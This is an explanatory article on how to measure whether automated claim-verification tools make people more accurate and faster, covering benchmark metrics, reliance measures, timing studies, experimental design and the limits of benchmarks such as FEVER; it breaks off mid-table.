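# Do automated claim-verification tools make people more accurate and faster? Measuring the effect, and why benchmark scores do not show it

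## What claim-verification tools do and how they are tested

A claim-verification tool is software that finds evidence about a statement, judges whether the statement is true, or does both. The research field is usually called automated fact-checking. It developed alongside organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, whose staff check what politicians and social media users say. A single check can take a professional several hours or even days. Early tools handled one step of that work. Someone can now paste a sentence into a chatbot with web search, which attempts all the steps and returns sources, an answer and a paragraph of reasons.

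Most of these tools are meant to help a person decide what to believe, publish or correct. Developers, however, mostly compare them by how often a tool's answers match an answer key, with no person involved. There has been much less study of whether tools with higher scores also make their users more accurate.

### From a claim to a verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which includes both reaching a verdict and justifying it. In the survey's example, which PolitiFact checked, Donald Trump said in the first US presidential debate of 2020 that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing".

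A person or program first has to pick that sentence out of a long transcript. The sentence must be checkable, meaning that evidence about it is within reach. "I woke up at 7 am today" fails because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" fails because it is a matter of taste. The sentence should also be check-worthy, meaning that the public would want to know whether it is true. The jobs claim meets both conditions. A professional fact-checker will then ask whether a colleague has already checked it, since politicians repeat themselves. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) treats this search for earlier fact-checks as a separate step.

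The tool then retrieves evidence. The sentence makes two claims, one about each administration, so the tool needs employment figures for both periods. It also needs a trustworthy source. Guo and colleagues point out that most research systems assume Wikipedia or the top search results are reliable, so "true" means only "consistent with that source". Many systems therefore label a claim "supported" or "refuted" instead of true or false.

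A tool could retrieve the right table and still go wrong when comparing the claim with the evidence. PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, which settles the first half of the claim. The second half depends on when the counting starts. Obama and Biden saw a gain of 916,000 jobs if the count starts with the recovery from the Great Recession, but an earlier start would include jobs lost in the recession. PolitiFact judged the later start the fairest because its figure for Trump also left out the pandemic losses.

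PolitiFact's verdict was "False". Some tools can return only two verdicts, some add a third for "not enough evidence", and some copy the graded scales of fact-checking organisations, which include ratings for half-true claims.

The last step is the explanation, the text that a tool writes to justify its verdict. It is easy to confuse with the evidence. In the jobs case, the evidence is the employment figures, and the explanation is the argument that leads from them to "False", including the reason for the starting date. Guo and colleagues judge evidence by whether it helps someone reach the correct verdict, and an explanation by whether it is readable, plausible and faithful to how the tool reached its verdict. An explanation can meet those standards even when the verdict is wrong, and so can convince a reader of a mistake.

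Some tools find evidence but don't give a verdict. Others go beyond a verdict and write a full fact-checking article, which was a task in the 2026 edition of CheckThat!, a recurring competition for research systems. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating AI agents for that task.

### Who uses the tools, and what they need

When developers name the users of their tools, they most often name professional fact-checkers. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, 53.3 per cent said that they had integrated AI tools into their work. Only 5.1 per cent used no AI, down from 20 per cent a year earlier. These figures do not measure the use of claim-verification tools specifically, because "AI tools" includes translation and video production. The nearest category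 is research and information gathering, for which 77.4 per cent use AI. Over the next three years, 73 per cent expect AI to play a supporting role and 5.8 per cent expect it to play a leading one.

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, asked ten fact-checkers from five continents what good support would consist of, and the answers differed for each step of their work. For spotting claims, they wanted little explanation, because a poor suggestion does little harm. For evidence, they wanted primary sources such as court documents and official statistics, whereas many tools offer news articles or Wikipedia. They also wanted to see what the tool had searched for. If a crucial piece of evidence is not publicly available, a useful tool would identify the gap so that the fact-checker can call an expert.

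They were most sceptical about verdicts. A confidence score without an explanation did not help. One participant asked how a confidence of 65 differed from 74, and another wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that a key report came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers. Above all, they needed steps that their own readers could repeat, and some avoided paid tools for that reason alone. Ten interviews from the summer of 2024 are too few to show how common each of these wishes is, and the chatbots that disappointed the participants have improved a great deal since. The demand for repeatable steps is likely to last longer, because it comes from the job rather than the state of the technology.

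Ordinary readers have less time and no editor to support them. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries it surveyed use chatbots for news each week, and a third of those users ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. Often the chatbot's own answer needs checking. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said that they check such output at least some of the time, for example against other online sources. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, so the true share may well be lower. These readers need a short answer, a source they can recognise and open, and a clear notice when the tool has found too little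 evidence to judge the claim.

The third group, which is less visible, is the people AI companies pay to rate the output of their models. Part of their job is to judge whether a long answer contains factual errors. The companies use the ratings to train the next model or to compare two versions of the current one. A rater may have to check dozens of claims in one answer, on an unfamiliar subject and under time pressure. Evidence shown beside each claim would save a lot of searching. Showing the tool's verdict is riskier, because a rater who simply copies it adds nothing the company couldn't get from the tool alone.

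Researchers often haven't specified which of these people their tools were for. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and found that 56 per cent described the intended use only vaguely. Typically, the stated aim was to identify misinformation, with no explanation of who would act on the result or how. Twenty-two per cent of the papers aimed at full automation and 18 per cent at helping people write fact-checks (a paper could have more than one aim).

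The balance seems to have since shifted towards assistance. *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.8 per cent of 102 papers from 2023 and 2024 aimed for full automation and 27.5 per cent for assistance. The comparison is rough because a language model sorted the later papers, and its labels often differed from those of human annotators. But if helping people is increasingly the stated aim, tests that leave them out are harder to justify.

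### Scoring the tool against reference labels

Developers usually test a tool on a benchmark, a fixed collection of claims. Each claim has a reference label, which is the answer that the benchmark's makers count as correct. Some benchmarks take both claims and labels from fact-checking organisations. Liar, for instance, has 12,836 short statements with six possible labels. Others, such as FEVER, contain claims that people wrote for the benchmark using Wikipedia. The developer runs the tool on every claim, and the tool's benchmark score is how often its answers match the labels. The test is inexpensive, anyone can repeat it, and developers can use it to compare two tools directly on the same material.

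There are several ways to count. Suppose a benchmark has 200 claims, of which 40 are false according to the reference labels, and a tool produces these verdicts:

| | Reference label "false" | Reference label "true" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's verdict "false" | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Tool's verdict "true" | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that agree with the labels, here (30 + 140) / 200, or 85 per cent. A program that answered "true" every time would reach 80 per cent without catching any false claims. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a tool's performance when one label is much more common than the other.

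Precision and recall measure only how well the tool identifies false claims. Precision is the share of the tool's "false" verdicts that are correct, here 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of the false claims that the tool catches, here 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a tool that labels more claims false will catch more false claims but also mislabel more true ones.

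F1 combines them into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool needs both to be high to get a high F1. The same calculation for the true claims gives an F1 of about 0.90 here. Many papers report the plain average of the two F1 scores, about 0.78 here, as "macro-F1", which also works for benchmarks with three or more labels. Researchers also use precision and recall to measure retrieval, counting relevant passages instead of correct verdicts.

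A single number hides things that matter to a user. Take a second tool with the figures reversed, a precision of 75 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent. Its F1 is the same 0.67. Now imagine a fact-checker who re-examines every claim that the tool calls false and lets the rest go. With the first tool she has 50 claims to go through, and 10 false ones escape her. With the second she has only 32, but 16 escape. Which is better depends on how much time she has and how much harm a missed falsehood does, and F1 contains neither. (All these numbers also inherit any mistakes in the reference labels.)

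### Comparing people who have the tool with people who do not

The other kind of test measures people's accuracy. Researchers take a set of claims with reference labels, give the tool to some participants and withhold it from others, preferably at random, and ask everyone for a verdict on each claim. The tool's effect on accuracy is the difference between assisted accuracy, which is how often people are right with the tool, and unaided accuracy, which is how often they are right without it. Researchers can also use this set-up to record time and trust. A tool will look better if the people without it have no other source of information than if they have a search engine.

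Whether a gain in a tool's benchmark score raises the assisted accuracy of its users depends on how much they rely on the tool and which verdicts have improved. A user who copies every verdict gets the whole benefit of a better tool, provided that the claims resemble those in the benchmark, while a user who ignores the tool gets none. Most people presumably fall somewhere between. If the new version does better only on claims that they judged correctly anyway, their assisted accuracy may not change. It could even fall if the new version also writes more persuasive explanations for the verdicts that are still wrong.

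Das, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early call for tests with users in *The state of human-centered NLP technology for fact-checking* (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language). In their review, online since December 2022, they found that researchers mostly tested single components of the pipeline and gave far less attention to usability and trust than to the accuracy of predictions. They end by asking for benchmarks and evaluation practices that measure "downstream human accuracy" and efficiency, meaning whether people check claims more accurately and faster. Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave similar advice after reading the 100 papers, saying that authors should study empirically whether the uses they propose work.

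Das and colleagues also outlined a possible design for such a study. Participants first check a set of claims with a tool they already have, such as an ordinary search engine. Next, they practice with the new tool on other, randomly chosen claims with the reference labels visible, to learn what kinds of mistakes to expect. They then recheck the first set with the new tool, and afterward complete a questionnaire and an interview. The design compares each participant's results with and without the new tool, which helps because people come to a claim with different prior beliefs.

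However, participants in this sketch see the test claims twice, so some of any improvement may come from the second look rather than the new tool. Another group that repeated the first set with the old tool would separate the two effects.

Das and colleagues recommend choosing a study's claims so that the tool is right about half of the true ones and half of the false ones, which prevents anyone from scoring well by guessing. This is a sensible way to test whether people can tell the tool's good verdicts from its bad ones, but it cannot show how much the tool would help in ordinary use, because the tool is made to be wrong half the time. Someone who copied every verdict from the tool in the table above would score 50 per cent in such a study and 85 per cent on the benchmark's own claims.

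## How to measure what people achieve with a tool

### Splitting assisted accuracy into its parts

Assisted accuracy depends on three quantities, and a benchmark estimates only one of them. Let p be tool-alone accuracy, a the share of claims that users judge correctly when the tool is right, and b the share that they judge correctly when the tool is wrong. Then:

assisted accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

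The benchmark score is an estimate of p and contains no information about a or b. Two invented tools show how much that can matter:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-alone accuracy (p) | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Users' accuracy when the tool is right (a) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Users' accuracy when the tool is wrong (b) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Assisted accuracy | 78.0% | 77.5% |

Users' accuracy is the share of claims the tool gets right times how often users are right on those claims, plus the share it gets wrong times how often users are right on those. For tool A this is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.780, and for tool B it is 0.88 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.15 ≈ 0.775. Tool B scores eight points higher on the benchmark, but its users are about half a point less accurate.

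Tool B's b could be lower than tool A's even if users have not become any lazier. Out of 100 claims, tool A gets 20 wrong. Suppose that eight of those mistakes are obvious, such as using evidence about a different person with the same name, and every user spots them. The other 12 are subtle, and users spot two of them. Users are then right on ten of the 20, so b is 0.50. Now suppose the developers fix only the eight obvious mistakes. Users still catch two of the 12 subtle ones, so b falls to 0.17. The eight repaired claims, which users still judge correctly, now count towards a and raise it from 0.85 to 0.86. Users give the same answers as before and are still right on 78 of the 100 claims, but a and b have moved almost all the way from tool A's values to tool B's. Both quantities depend on which claims the tool gets wrong as well as on how people behave, so a researcher who measures b for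 one version of a tool cannot assume that it holds for the next.

By the same formula, people are more accurate than the tool only if the mistakes they catch, (1 − p) × b, outnumber the correct verdicts they overturn, p × (1 − a). In every 100 claims, Tool A's users catch 10 mistakes but overturn 12 correct verdicts, so they are less accurate than the tool. Tool B's users also overturn about 12 correct verdicts, and the tool makes only 12 mistakes, so they could not do better than the tool even if they caught every one.

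Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) analyse this relationship for decisions with two options in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. They warn against reporting accuracy alone, because anything that makes people follow a good tool more often can raise their accuracy without making them better at spotting its mistakes. For example, if tool A's users copied every verdict, their accuracy would rise from 78 to 80 per cent.

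### Over-reliance and under-reliance

When only two verdicts are possible, the rate of over-reliance is 1 − b and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − a. (With a third verdict, such as "not enough evidence", a user can reject the tool's wrong answer and still give another wrong one, so researchers have to count those cases separately.) But some of these errors are ones that people would have made anyway. To find out how many, researchers need an unaided group that judges the same claims. If that group is right on a share u of the claims that the tool gets right, and on a share v of those that it gets wrong, the tool's effect on accuracy is:

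p × (a − u) + (1 − p) × (b − v)

Tool B's b is 0.15, meaning that its users get 15 per cent of claims right when the tool's verdict is wrong. If the unaided group also gets 15 per cent of those claims right, the claims are hard and the tool has not made users less accurate on them. If the unaided group gets 60 per cent right, seeing the wrong verdict has made users get 45 fewer claims right in every 100.

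An unaided group yields only averages, though, and cannot show who changed their mind. For that, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask each person to answer first, then show the advice, then ask again. They ignore the cases in which the person and the tool agreed from the start, since nobody can tell there whether the person relied on the tool. Two ratios remain:

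relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the tool's right answer / times the person began wrong and the tool was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer / times the person began right and the tool was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the tool's verdict, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most. Relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent without highlighting and 38.9 per cent with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent without highlighting and 69.5 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The highlighting seems to have helped people accept good advice without making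 them noticeably more likely to accept bad advice. The effect on accuracy was small. After people saw the advice, their accuracy fell by 1.6 points without highlighting and rose by 2.5 points with it.

Reporting only one of the two ratios can make a result look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants had higher relative AI reliance with explanations that included examples than with explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than with no explanation.

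The two-step design does not reflect how most people work. Someone who pastes a rumour into a chatbot seldom writes down a verdict first, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. Even so, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used this design.

They also found that researchers define the terms differently. Ten of the studies used an older definition of over-reliance that includes cases where the person starts out wrong, the tool is also wrong, and the person ends up wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases, as do the ten studies that follow them. Two papers can therefore report quite different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

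### When two changes cancel out

A pilot study of loan decisions shows why researchers should report a and b separately. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 121 people online and had each of them decide on 12 loan applications. A computer model recommended lending or refusing, and the researchers had chosen the applications so that it was right on eight and wrong on four. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the profit or loss that the model predicted for each option. (A third group saw which features of an application mattered most to the model.)

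| Share of correct decisions | Model right (8 applications) | Model wrong (4 applications) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | about 80% | 38.0% | 65.9% |
| With predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 29.1% | 65.5% |

People who saw the predicted outcomes followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about four points on the two-thirds of applications where the model was right, which added 2.6 points overall. It fell by nine points on the remaining third, which subtracted 3.0. Because these effects nearly cancel, a reader who looked only at the last column would conclude that the predicted outcomes made no difference.

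With so few participants, these differences could be chance, and Jakubik and colleagues present them as preliminary. Either way, a tool's effect on people's overall accuracy depends on how often it errs. On its own data, the model was right 85 per cent of the time. If people had behaved the same way with a model that accurate, the predicted outcomes would have raised their accuracy from roughly 74 to 76 per cent, even though they were worse at catching its mistakes.

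### Telling true claims from false ones

Many studies of misinformation use a different measure, discernment:

discernment = share of true claims believed − share of false claims believed

Someone who believes 70 per cent of the true claims and 30 per cent of the false ones has a discernment of 40 points, the difference between the two. Someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero. A tool can make people more sceptical of all claims, and discernment does not fully separate this from getting better at spotting false ones. Suppose that, after using a tool, the first person believes 50 per cent of the true claims and 15 per cent of the false ones. Their discernment has dropped to 35 points, but the drop alone does not show whether they have become worse at telling claims apart or just harder to convince.

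Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a separate number for each. If H is the share of true claims believed and F the share of false claims believed, then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The person's sensitivity barely changed, from 1.05 before the tool to 1.04 after it. Bias rose from 0 to 0.52, so the person now needs more convincing before believing any claim. The calculation assumes that impressions of true and false claims each follow a bell curve with the same spread. This will not always be true, so researchers should also publish H and F.

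The same method works for reliance if H is a, the share of right verdicts that people follow, and F is 1 − b, the share of wrong verdicts that they follow. Tool A's users have a sensitivity of 1.04. Tool B's users follow 86 per cent of its right verdicts and 85 per cent of its wrong ones, a sensitivity of 0.04, so they barely distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which participants either followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This does not show that explanations improved their judgment, because participants followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. The effect of explanations on following the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0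 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

### Time, and what it is worth

The simplest measure of time is minutes per claim. The clock should run from the moment the claim appears until the person submits a verdict, including time spent waiting for the tool and opening its sources. A few very long checks can distort the average, so it helps to report the median too.

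Correct verdicts per minute, the number of correct verdicts divided by the total minutes spent, combines speed and accuracy. Suppose people with a search engine take six minutes per claim and are right 64 per cent of the time, while people with tool A take four minutes and are right 78 per cent of the time. They reach 6.4 and 11.7 correct verdicts an hour, respectively. The weakness of this measure is that people can score well by rushing. Someone who decided by coin flip every five seconds would average 360 correct and 360 wrong verdicts an hour.

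A net benefit avoids that by putting a price on both errors and minutes:

net benefit per claim = C × (fall in the error rate) + w × (minutes saved)

where C is the cost of an error and w the cost of a minute. If an error costs $20 and a minute $1, tool A is worth 20 × 0.14 + 1 × 2, or $4.80 per claim. Now take a tool that cuts the time from six minutes to two but lowers accuracy from 64 to 60 per cent. At the same prices it is worth $3.20 per claim. If an error costs $200, it loses $4.00 per claim, and the break-even point is $100. Nobody knows the exact price of a wrong fact-check, so a study should give the result for a range of prices. Where missing a falsehood does more harm than wrongly flagging a true claim, the two errors need separate prices.

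Payoffs of this kind also let researchers compare people's results with those of a rational decision-maker facing the same task, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) does. The paper divides the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Training that simply urges people to trust the tool more, or less, could recover at most the first loss.

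### Why researchers should log time

Asking people whether a tool saved them time is easy, but they can say it did when it actually slowed them down. The clearest evidence comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, taking two hours on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer.

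Developers reported how long each task had taken soon after finishing it, and METR had screen recordings for comparison. The developers seem to have remembered the hours they had just worked fairly well, but they misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Checking a claim may take only a few minutes, so rounding alone could hide a real difference in self-reported times. Software should do the timing instead.

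The 19 per cent figure is out of date as an estimate of what AI does for developers. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say they do not trust its results, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The raw estimates were that AI reduced the time taken by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial (confidence interval: 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and by 4 per cent for new recruits (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more) (METR, 2026). Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The true saving is therefore probably larger. Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours, because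 they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

Self-reports are still unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of such estimates. One is that its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest increases in the value of their work. Usage logs can also mislead if there is no comparison group. METR (2026) noted in February that transcripts of work with a coding agent leave out everything people do without AI, so time savings calculated from them probably overstate the overall gain.

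Studies of claim-verification tools will probably meet the same reluctance as people get used to asking a chatbot. One solution is to give everyone a tool and vary which one. *METR's Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants worked on the same programming task with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight. This design can show whether a better tool improves people's results, but not whether either tool is better than working without one.

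### Three meanings of trust

Researchers use "trust" for what people say about a tool, for what they do with its advice, and for how well either matches the tool's record. They usually measure what people say with questionnaire items such as "I think I can trust the AI". These answers predict behaviour only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendation, so stated reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less. In the hotel-review experiment, people rated their trust at an average of 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, although they were more willing to accept correct advice when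 the words were highlighted.

Researchers often measure behaviour by how frequently a person's final answer matches the tool's, but this includes claims on which the two would have agreed anyway. A stricter measure is the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the tool's answer. Both measure how much people follow the tool, but not whether they were right to follow it.

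Calibration measures how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. If someone is "90 per cent sure" of each of 50 verdicts and 35 are correct, their accuracy is 70 per cent and they are overconfident by 20 points. Similarly, users' trust in a tool is well calibrated when they follow it more often on the kinds of claims where it is more often right.

Better calibration does not necessarily make people more accurate. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 profiles, then made predictions for 40 more, and after each one chose whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Some also saw how confident the AI was, in the form "correct N times out of 10" for similar people.

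As the researchers had hoped, people who saw the confidence figures chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80 per cent, whereas people who did not see them relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. But final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The likely reason is that people and the AI struggled with the same profiles. Participants on their own were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When it was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from switching to its answer. When it was unsure, people were right to doubt it, but their own answers were no better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibration would help where people know things that the AI does not. A fact-checker who can telephone a source might well know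 such things, but a reader with only the same web pages as the tool might not. Another approach is to divide the claims between people and the tool, as Google DeepMind has tried with paid raters. Zhang and colleagues' study had only nine people in each of eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

### Designing the comparison

All of these measures need a fair comparison. If people choose when to use a tool, they may save it for the hardest claims, which would make it look useless or harmful. Random assignment prevents this. Researchers can assign each person to one condition throughout, or assign a condition separately for each claim. The second option needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, but someone who has seen the tool's sources for 20 claims may search differently on the twenty-first. Even with random assignment, the comparison can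 be biased if people leave claims unfinished. In METR's second trial, one developer finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Researchers should therefore report how many claims people abandoned in each condition.

The comparison group should have ordinary web search, since that is what most people would otherwise use. Suppose people get 55 per cent of claims right from memory, 74 per cent with a search engine and 78 per cent with the tool. The tool's gain is 23 points over memory but only 4 over search. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results, so researchers have to decide whether to allow these answers, and they have to record what people saw. METR's first trial allowed search engines in the condition without AI, even though some search engines use AI.

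The mix of true and false claims can matter as much as the tool. For example, people using a search engine might reject 60 per cent of false claims and accept 85 per cent of true ones. With the tool, they would reject 90 per cent of the false claims but accept 70 per cent of the true ones.

| Share of claims that are false | Accuracy with search | Accuracy with the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
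| 50% | 72.5% | 80.0% | +7.5 points |
| 10% | 82.5% | 72.0% | −10.5 points |

In a laboratory study with equal numbers of true and false claims, the tool would appear clearly successful. In a setting where one claim in ten is false, the same behaviour makes people considerably less accurate, and three-quarters of the claims they reject are true. Discernment rises from 45 to 60 points in both cases, so it would not reveal the problem. Researchers should use a share of false claims close to the one users meet, or at least publish accuracy on true and false claims separately so that readers can recalculate overall accuracy for other shares. The result would still be approximate, because people who rarely meet a false claim may become less watchful.

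Studies also tend to include more of the tool's mistakes than users would normally see. Das and colleagues recommend showing people equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts. The hotel-review experiment used that mix, although the tool was 86 per cent accurate. The selection of cases also lowered the loan model's accuracy from 85 to 67 per cent, and the income model's from 84 to 75. People who see so many mistakes may learn to distrust the tool.

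The choice of participants also matters. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, whose results may not carry over to professional fact-checkers. To find out whether people lose the habit of checking for themselves, researchers need to test them later without the tool.

Finally, a study has to allow for chance in its choice of claims as well as of people. If n people judge the same m claims, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly:

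A/n + B/m + E/(n × m)

A stands for differences between people, B for differences between claims in how much the tool helps, and E for everything else. Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one. If the tool's effect varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 11 points either way with 12 claims and about 4 with 100, however many people take part. Treating every answer as independent leaves out this variation and makes the result look far more certain than it is.

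The problem is worst for b, which depends only on the claims that the tool gets wrong. In the loan study, all the evidence about how people handled bad advice came from the same four applications. Zhang and colleagues drew a new random set of profiles for each participant, so their results depend less on a few particular cases. Errors become harder to collect as tools improve. A tool that is wrong 5 per cent of the time must check about 2,000 claims to make 100 mistakes. A workable compromise is to show one group extra mistakes, to measure b, and to give another group the tool with its ordinary error rate, to see whether people behave differently when it is usually right.

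## What benchmark scores leave out

A benchmark score may be a poor estimate of how accurate a tool would be on the claims people bring to it. Better datasets can improve that estimate, but even a perfect estimate would leave out what people do with the tool's answers.

### FEVER and the claims people want checked

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the field's most widely used benchmarks, a set of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. An annotator saw one sentence from the introduction of a popular page and wrote short claims from it, each about a single fact. The annotator then altered these claims, for example by negating them, swapping one person or place for another, or making them more general. In a separate step, annotators who did not know the original sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first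 two labels, they also marked the Wikipedia sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

FEVER has two scores. The simpler one is accuracy on the three labels, where guessing gets about 33 per cent. The stricter one counts a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the tool also returns a complete set of the sentences marked as evidence. For example, to support the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, a tool must return one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, that gives the county's rank. Thorne and colleagues' first system scored 50.9 per cent on verdicts alone and 31.9 per cent when it also had to find the evidence.

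The stricter score is closer to what a fact-checker needs, but it depends on how thoroughly the annotators searched. Ordinary annotators marked only 72 per cent of the usable sentences that expert annotators found with no time limit. A tool could therefore lose marks for finding good evidence that the annotators had missed. To deal with this, the organisers of the benchmark's first competition annotated the new evidence that competing systems found and added it to the test set, as *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) explains.

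The labels follow a strict rule about what counts as refuting a claim. Thorne and colleagues wanted "Shakira is Canadian" labelled "not enough info" even if the annotator had found a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because she could be a citizen of both countries. Most people who asked a friend whether Shakira is Canadian would expect to hear "no, she's Colombian".

The claims themselves are also unlike the ones people want checked. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, recruited 1,025 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to enter statements they were unsure about into an AI fact-checking system. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had 2,473 claims from 457 people. A language model then sorted these claims, and 2,500 random ones from FEVER, along five dimensions: topic,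 form, whether evidence could settle them, what they were about, and the time they referred to. Some of the largest differences were:

| Share of claims | Submitted by people | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: entertainment, lifestyle and miscellaneous | 16.1% | 63.2% |
| Topic: health and medicine | 13.9% | 1.7% |
| Form: plain description, without statistics, causes or value judgements | 72.1% | 95.9% |
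| Evidence could not settle the claim | 21.4% | 3.1% |
| About an individual person | 19.2% | 53.5% |
| About the past | 18.6% | 55.6% |

Ghafouri and colleagues say that evidence could not settle roughly one in four claims, although their figure of 21.4 per cent is nearer one in five. Even that may be too high, because they told the model to label predictions and conspiracy theories without any factual basis as unverifiable, and to prefer that label in doubtful cases. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and people who are paid to think of a claim may not enter what they would look up at home. Still, the same model with the same instructions put only 3.1 per cent of FEVER's claims in this group, so the way it applied the label is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two sets of claims.

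A useful tool would flag claims that evidence cannot settle, such as "It's morally wrong to tax the rich". FEVER barely tests for this. Its "not enough info" label mostly covers ordinary facts that Wikipedia does not confirm or contradict, so a tool could score well on those and still label a moral judgement "true" or "false".

### Scores that do not carry over

A system that does well on one dataset can fail on the next. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested nine models on four datasets. AVeriTeC has real claims from fact-checking websites, with evidence from the open web. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, and ClimateCheck has climate claims from social media. For both, the evidence consists of abstracts of scientific papers. ClimateFEVER has climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia. (FEVER itself was too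 large for their computing budget.) These are some of the macro-F1 scores:

| | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word statistics of the claim, no evidence | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

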